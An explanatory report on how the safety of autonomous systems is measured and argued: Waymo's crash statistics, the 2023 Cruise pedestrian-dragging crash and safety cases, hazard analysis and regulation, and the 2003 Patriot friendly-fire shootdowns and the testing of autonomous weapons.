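Waymo wrote the original studies and also supplies the crash reports and the mileage. It points out that journals reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is a better independent check because it reached a similar result with its own method, but it also relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang found that these descriptions often omit information. Of 512 crashes where the report form listed a police agency, at least 237 had descriptions that didn't mention the police. When a language model read the descriptions, its output also tended to reflect the companies' point of view. Contact data showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's output matched the contact data in only seven of them.

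Another objection is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this a "way too low" bar, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car safe. Waymo replies that it aims to measure the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

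Average drivers are a fair benchmark for judging the effect of replacing them, but a robotaxi may replace a professional driver instead. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human benchmark, though Waymo had then reported only about one million miles. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims across 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer claims than people driving recent cars, and 92% fewer than all drivers.

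Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because they have no occupants to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. Waymo notes that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since crashes in which an airbag deployed are also down by 82%, empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction in injuries.

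The total of 271 million miles covers many versions of the software. Waymo replies that recent versions account for most of the miles, and that dividing the data would leave too few crashes for each version. Both points are true, but the combined record still doesn't show how safe each version is. If one version drives 17 million miles in a month without a serious crash, the upper bound on its serious crash rate is 3 ÷ 17, or 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. That record could show that the new version is probably no worse than human drivers, but not that it is as good as the previous version. Waymo relies on its internal safety case to approve each release.

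The evidence is also limited to certain places. The hub compares only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare separately, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities where Waymo has not yet launched, or to other companies. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

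When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, it can request information from a remote worker. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance programme follows good industry practice and that the cars are still autonomous. Whether the cars count as autonomous matters little to passengers and pedestrians, because the crash rate measures the cars and the remote workers together. If Waymo gave each worker many more cars to help, the old crash rate might no longer apply. Such a change would be hard to study with the federal data, which don't distinguish between advising a car and driving it remotely.

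### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect in which the cars could slow or stop for a bus, then drive past while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

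Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. It filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the illegal passes of stopped buses added nothing to the 183 injury crashes. Suppose one illegal pass in 1,000 hits a child and the fleet makes 100 such passes a year. The fleet would then hit one child every ten years on average, too few to detect in a total that grows by dozens of injury crashes a year. To find this kind of fault, investigators need to count violations and divide by the number of stopped buses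 the cars encounter.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect behind Waymo's school-bus violations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had updated the software, and that the agency withheld the total. Any violation after that date suggests that the update did not fully work. But Waymo has probably driven more miles since the update than before it, so most incidents could fall after that date even if the update had made them somewhat rarer per mile. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

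In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened another federal investigation in response, according to Teoh and colleagues. One collision is not evidence of a repeated fault, and Waymo's overall record with pedestrians is good. Its hub lists seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. But these totals cannot show whether the cars drive slowly enough when children are arriving at school. The human benchmark uses yearly average mileage, so Waymo cannot adjust it for the time of day.

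## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and the safety case

Regulators increasingly ask for safety cases like the one Waymo uses internally. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how much can depend on one assumption in such an argument. A driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

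Most of the facts come from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told officials.

### The crash at Fifth and Market

Shortly before 9:30 pm on 2 October, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the junction, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

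| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 miles per hour without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering at 19.1 miles per hour |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
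| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again with her underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels' rotation and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

The car moved again because of two errors. After a collision, the software used the object's last recorded position to work out which part of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was so low and so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for this side impact it directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software searched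 for a better place to stop.

Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault contributed to the crash. The software followed its instructions, which were inadequate for a person under the car. The car stopped dragging the woman because her body held back a wheel, and a software check meant for mechanical problems treated the mismatch in the wheel's motion as a malfunction.

### Whether the car could have avoided her

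According to Exponent, a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The Nissan struck her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. For an expected hazard, Exponent allows a reaction time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, which reduces the total to between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds, just enough for a driver who had been watching her with concern.

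Exponent calculated that the software could have prevented the collision by issuing a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact. But it also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. These findings are hard to reconcile, because braking at that point would have left about two seconds to spare.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the same data to criticise the design. He points out that the car accelerated by eight miles per hour while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach someone in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were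 consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with the car's own route. After the Nissan hit her, the software repeatedly lost track of her, and the car eventually braked for an unidentified object.

Koopman's main recommendation is that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every nearby person is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. Cruise had remote staff who could have checked, and they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman adds in a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

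### What Cruise told officials

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff met several agencies that day, planning to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Internet problems probably prevented officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive.

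California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives a different account of its meeting with Cruise. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had played. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October because it judged the cars unsafe and because of the omission.

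Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, one day and ten days after the crash. In 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required Cruise to report its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. Cruise also admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

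The investigations have limits. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and neither firm reviewed Cruise's wider safety practices. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

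### A small safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers in San Francisco without a driver". Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The smaller claims might be that the car avoids collisions at least as well as a careful driver, that it does not make injuries worse after a collision, and that the company finds and corrects dangerous behaviour.

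Here is how a company might support the second of these. The example is invented, and is not taken from Cruise's documents.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A. The car detects every collision with a person | Track tests with dummies | The dummies are hit in the ways that people are |
| B. It identifies where the impact was | Replays of recorded impacts | The sensors can see the person just before contact |
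| C. It then responds safely | Simulated collisions of each type | After a side impact, stopping at the roadside is safest |
| D. It recognises a suitable place to stop | Checks of the map | Lane edges on the map are correct |

In the San Francisco crash, claim A held because the software detected a collision, but the assumptions behind B, C and D all failed. Even with better lidar or a corrected map, the assumption behind C would still have been dangerous, because a person hit by the side of a car can also fall under its wheels.

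There were good reasons for that assumption. Another vehicle may hit a car that stops in traffic, and stranded robotaxis had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco that summer. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Koopman objects that the name overstates the stop's safety, because the stop does not necessarily minimise the risk to everyone. Pulling over can protect other traffic while injuring someone the car has already hit.

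Cruise's driving record was unlikely to reveal the defect in advance. The crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 units of its driving system, estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, five million miles of driving had a 5% to 39% chance of revealing it. A fleet with the same defect that drove as much as Waymo's, about four million miles a week, would have such a collision once every two and a half weeks to six months.

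Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in the October crash, which corrects its response to that kind of collision. A safety case would also require the company to look for other situations where it had relied on the same assumption, such as when a car pulls over because of a fault while somebody is leaning on it.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Engineers need a list of what could go wrong before they can argue that a system is safe. Making that list is called hazard analysis. In one traditional method, failure mode and effects analysis, they go through the parts of a machine and consider how each could fail. This would cover a dead lidar or a leaking brake, but no part of the Cruise car had broken.

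Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines commands as well as parts. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and Leveson and John Thomas describe four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018):

1. List the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, with the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
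3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why a controller might do any of these things, for example because its information about the world is wrong.

Applied to the command "pull over after a collision", the third step gives results like these:

| Command | How it could cause harm |
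|---|---|
| Withheld | The car stays in a busy lane and another vehicle hits it |
| Given | The car moves while a person is underneath |
| Given too early | The car moves before remote staff have looked at the scene |
| Continued too long | The car keeps going after something has caught on a wheel |

The last three rows all describe the San Francisco crash. A competent team would very probably have written down the second of them, and Cruise's engineers had evidently thought of something similar, since they designed the software to keep the car stopped after some collisions. The fourth step was harder, because the team would have had to notice that the lidar could not detect someone low against the bumper and that the software would then misclassify the impact.

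Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical", according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Koopman quotes. But STPA doesn't require anyone to imagine the whole sequence. A child who trips or a cyclist who falls in front of the car could end up in the same blind spot with no Nissan involved, so it is reasonable to think the method would have found the hazard, although such a table is much easier to fill in after the crash. Managers also might not act on a hazard once it is found, especially when the remedy leaves more cars standing in traffic.

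### UL 4600 and the Uber crash

UL 4600, the best-known standard for safety cases of this kind, was developed after an earlier death. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier path each time. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB criticised both the driver and Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk.

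Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020, with Koopman as its principal author. The standard is voluntary and sets no pass mark for driving. It requires a company to write a safety case, which must address each hazard and common mistake listed in the standard or explain why it doesn't need to. It also requires an independent assessment.

A company that follows UL 4600 has to keep testing its safety case after the cars are in service. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim or assumption in the safety case still holds. A crash rate alone is a poor indicator because it doesn't identify which assumption failed.

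For claim B in the small safety case, an indicator could be the share of minor bumps in which the software gets the point of impact wrong. Suppose a fleet has one contact of any kind every 50,000 miles, and the software gets 5% of the locations wrong. After five million miles there would be 100 contacts and five errors. If the safety case allows one error in 1,000, engineers would know that the claim was false, even if all five bumps were harmless. For claim C, the indicator could be the number of times a car moves after touching a person before anyone has confirmed that moving is safe, with a limit of zero.

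Indicators work only if someone measures the right thing and reports the result honestly. After the San Francisco crash, remote contractors almost immediately saw the car pulling over, but Cruise's response team first classed the event as a minor collision. A safety case that depends on learning from incidents would need evidence that such information reaches the people who can stop the fleet.

### Safety cases in law

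The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. They take a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also lists audits of the company's safety management, checks on whether its simulations are credible, and continuous monitoring of vehicles on the road.

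There are two sets of rules because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union, where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. The European Commission (2025) explains that a new UN regulation enters into force unless enough countries object within six months of being notified. On that timetable, No. 185 could not take effect before late December 2026, although UN News expected the new framework to take effect within about a month. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises similar requirements in the other set, a Global Technical Regulation. That regulation takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so its adoption did not change American law.

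Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, aims for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government will use a statement of safety principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle, and its consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that developers submit a safety case with each application. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that parts of the Act that allow automated taxi and bus services have come into effect, but that the full system for authorising vehicles is still being developed.

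The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the United States in February 2026, would require a safety case for each version of a driving system before sale. PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* lists the bill as still in committee, with a deadline of 30 September 2027 for the detailed rule. Briceno's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (2026) reported that a House panel had advanced it by 12 votes to 11. A separate transport bill with rules for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles passed its committee by 62 to 2 in May, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

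Much of the opposition to the SELF DRIVE Act concerns who would check the safety case. Under the January draft, manufacturers could certify their own. States could not regulate a vehicle whose safety case was on file with NHTSA, though Smart Cities Dive notes a possible exception for rules on vehicles already in use. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about the extent of federal authority. The Cruise case supports the objection, because a state agency suspended the company's permit. If filing a self-certified safety case displaces state oversight, the law should at least require an independent review of it.

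### The dispute over safety cases

Leveson is also a prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that people who are asked to show that a system is safe will, because of confirmation bias, look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of hazard analysis.

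The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. They left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser did not properly challenge their work.

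Haddon-Cave's review proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter, keeping them closer to the people who operate the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases" to encourage more scepticism. Defenders of the method also argue that the alternative is often a test score, which conceals assumptions that a safety case would state. A record of five million miles without injuring a pedestrian doesn't show what the car does when someone is underneath it. If a safety case states that "after a side impact, stopping at the roadside is safest", reviewers can look for exceptions.

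Both sides can accept writing the strongest objections into the safety case itself as a remedy. Next to claim C, the team writing the case would have to add "unless the person is under the car" and provide evidence that rules this out. Leveson's criticism still applies if the same team chooses the objections, because it may choose ones it can easily answer.

There is little direct evidence of how well reviewers find flaws. William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues examined real safety arguments for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) and found faulty reasoning in them. The finding shows that bad arguments can survive review, but not how often they do. For a 2017 NASA report, David Rinehart, Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They collected evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of safety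 cases, much of it from experience rather than experiments.

Calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves does not solve the problem. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for doing this and showed that they could give implausible results. They also found that the inventors had usually supported their methods with a worked example instead of a controlled test.

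A regulator could test its reviewers by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find. If each of two reviewers independently misses 30% of the flaws, 9% will get past both. Two reviewers with the same training would probably let more through because they would tend to make the same mistakes, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

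## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and tests of autonomous weapons

A weapon is built to cause harm, so its testers have to measure two kinds of error: missing an enemy and attacking a friend. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify targets and fire at them automatically. A summary report by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

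### How the Patriot mistook two aircraft for missiles

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed the missile coming straight at the battery, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), describes how one safeguard after another failed:

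| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classification by flight path | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them |
| Encrypted friend-or-foe signal | The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display |
| Unencrypted friend-or-foe signal | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Information from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
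| The crew's judgement | The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system |

The inquiry thought the missing communications equipment might also explain the missing codes, so one late shipment may have removed two safeguards. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed.

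After this accident, some units put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution contributed to the second shootdown. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted position, found no missile there, and homed in on the F/A-18.

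In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for part of an enemy battery and fired at it. Nobody was hurt.

The Patriot's record looks very bad or very good depending on the denominator. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the system shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board considered how often a battery observed a friendly aircraft. With 60 batteries deployed, this could have happened millions of times, and even a very small chance of error each time could produce an accident.

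### What earlier tests had found

At a rate of one shootdown per 20,500 sorties, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had about a 5% chance of producing one. Testers would have needed about 61,000 flights for a 95% chance, so the tests could easily have missed the problem.

Exercises and tests had revealed the Patriot's identification problems before the 2003 shootdowns. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in another in April 2002. The Defense Science Board says that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly in many exercises, and that it "remains puzzled" why nobody fixed the system. Operational testing had also revealed the risk that a Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Ding's *Machine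 Failing* (2024) says that the Army neither corrected this fault nor included it in the operators' training.

The false track behind the second shootdown was harder to find. Ding explains that such "ghost tracks" could appear when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), reports in *PATRIOT/MEADS Combined Aggregate Program* that testers had only one flight simulator for feeding targets to a battery during the system's main operational test, so they could test only one battery at a time. The test therefore could not reveal interference between batteries.

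After the war, DOT&E recommended testing Patriot during large exercises with many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons. In its report for 2005, it repeated that a proper test of a battalion needed simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Two years later, it still listed the recommendation about exercises as unresolved.

### Developmental and operational testing

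The US military distinguishes between two kinds of test. In developmental testing, which is mostly verification, engineers check whether a weapon meets its technical requirements, usually under controlled conditions. In operational testing, which is mostly validation, ordinary troops use the weapon as they would in combat, to find out whether it is effective and suitable for them.

In a March 2004 flight test, the Patriot system fired two interceptors at a target that imitated a short-range ballistic missile, and the first destroyed it. In a second test that September, the system destroyed a similar target and a cruise missile almost simultaneously. The tests showed that the interceptors could destroy such targets, but the decision to fire was easy because everyone already knew that the objects were targets.

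A realistic test would make that decision hard. For the Patriot, it would include several batteries, crews with normal training, crowded skies, aircraft with faulty transponders and an opponent trying to confuse the radar. It would also leave out some equipment, because armies often go to war without everything they had in training.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

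The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing that accounts for adversaries who adapt. Scharre (2023), who had helped to write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, noted that the original directive said these measures would "ensure" that the weapons work as intended, while the new one says they will "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It is weaker than the original but more accurate, since no test can ensure that a weapon will never fail.

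Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes exceptions, including one for human-supervised weapons defending a base or a vehicle against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would arguably qualify, so the policy might not have required senior officials to review the weapon that shot down the Tornado.

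It is hard to tell how much difference the review makes. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report, which identified no weapon that had gone through it, and a Pentagon official declined to say in 2023 whether any had. How a weapon is classified also matters. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous because its own rules restrict how troops use them. A commander under pressure could quickly lift such a restriction, and the weapon would then operate in a mode that the senior officials might never have approved.

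On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and review it every year (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a hasty rewrite that "compresses" testing (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether the department had considered that an enemy might provoke such accidents to turn allies against hosting American forces (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

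### Why sampling fails against an enemy

Most of the statistics used for cars and civil drones assume that future trips will have the same mix of conditions as past ones. But unlike a careless driver near a robotaxi, an enemy studies an autonomous weapon's mistakes in order to cause more of them.

Suppose a drone fails to recognise enemy vehicles in 2% of test scenes, and in every one of those failures the vehicles are under netting. Once the enemy finds this out, it will put netting over every vehicle, and the drone will fail nearly every time. Importance sampling cannot correct the 2% estimate, because the enemy decides how common each situation is after seeing the weapon.

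Testers can respond by having a team play the enemy and letting it change tactics after each trial. Like the simulation searches, this reveals weaknesses but gives no failure rate, and the real enemy may be more inventive or have equipment the team lacks.

Jamming causes a different problem because a single jammer can cut the radio links of ten drones in the same second, making them fail together. Shared software can also cause simultaneous failures. A commentary in Small Wars Journal argues that an identification error like the Patriot's would today recur in every weapon running the same AI model.

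Preparing for an unpredictable enemy can also make friendly fire more likely. The British inquiry wanted the Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as a missile to be much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria would probably have saved the Tornado, but they could have let through a missile Iraq was not known to have. A test that counts only friendly aircraft shot down, or only enemy missiles missed, can therefore favour a design that makes more of the other error.

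### Measuring the crew and the machine together

When a person can veto an attack, the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft is a product of two quantities:

P(shootdown) = P(system misclassifies the aircraft) × P(crew fails to stop the attack, given the misclassification).

Suppose the system misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise 41 false alarms along with the nine real ones. The outcome would then depend heavily on the crew:

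| Crew | Friendly aircraft shot down | Missiles engaged | Score in a test with enemy missiles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at every alarm | 41 | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Rejects 95% of false alarms and 10% of real ones | 2 | 8 of 9 | 90% |
| Rejects every alarm | 0 | 0 of 9 | 0% |

In a test without friendly aircraft, the most dangerous crew gets the best score. Trusting this system would make sense in a heavy missile attack, because with 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft it would raise about one false alarm in ten such attacks. In Iraq, the Defense Science Board counted more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, four out of five of the system's alarms would be false. The Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy attacks but were a poor match for the war in Iraq.

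Experiments show that people can pay less attention when a machine is reliable. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students with a very reliable computer aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to point out, while those without an aid missed 3% of the same events. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who monitored an automated system while doing other tasks caught 82% of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant.

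These were laboratory tasks with volunteers, so the percentages do not carry over to soldiers in a war, but they point to a difficulty in testing any crew. By the 3/n rule, testers need 60 false alarms with no misses to show at 95% confidence that crews miss fewer than one in 20. If false alarms occur naturally once in 1,000 flights, that takes 60,000 flights. Testers could plant 60 in one week, but the crew would soon expect them and become more suspicious than it would be on duty. An Army general described that duty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A fairer test would hide one false alarm in weeks of routine work for each of 60 crews, but that would be slow and expensive.

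Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The second probability in the formula is then close to 1, and the veto adds almost no protection. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, similarly concludes that human control has become "effectively meaningless" in some situations. Hawley therefore recommends in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the Army test the weapon, its crew and the surrounding organisation as one unit.

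After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each attack, and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. This is a good reason to include more unscripted events in the tests.

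More human control also slows the defence. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, and the rule did no harm mainly because Iraq launched no more of them. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports a high level of automation against mass attacks, which could overwhelm a crew that checked every target.

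### Fast fielding and independent testing

The Pentagon now wants drones and anti-drone weapons much sooner. Its planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

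A serious argument for this position is that test ranges are small and scripted, and enemies change their tactics faster than a formal trial can follow. Ding blames the Patriot accidents partly on a slow, one-way development process, in which operators first used the system when it was too late to redesign it. He cites as a better model the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which its developers repaired during the operation that flew out more than 120,000 people. A month of war also tested the Patriot against 41,000 sorties, more than any exercise could include.

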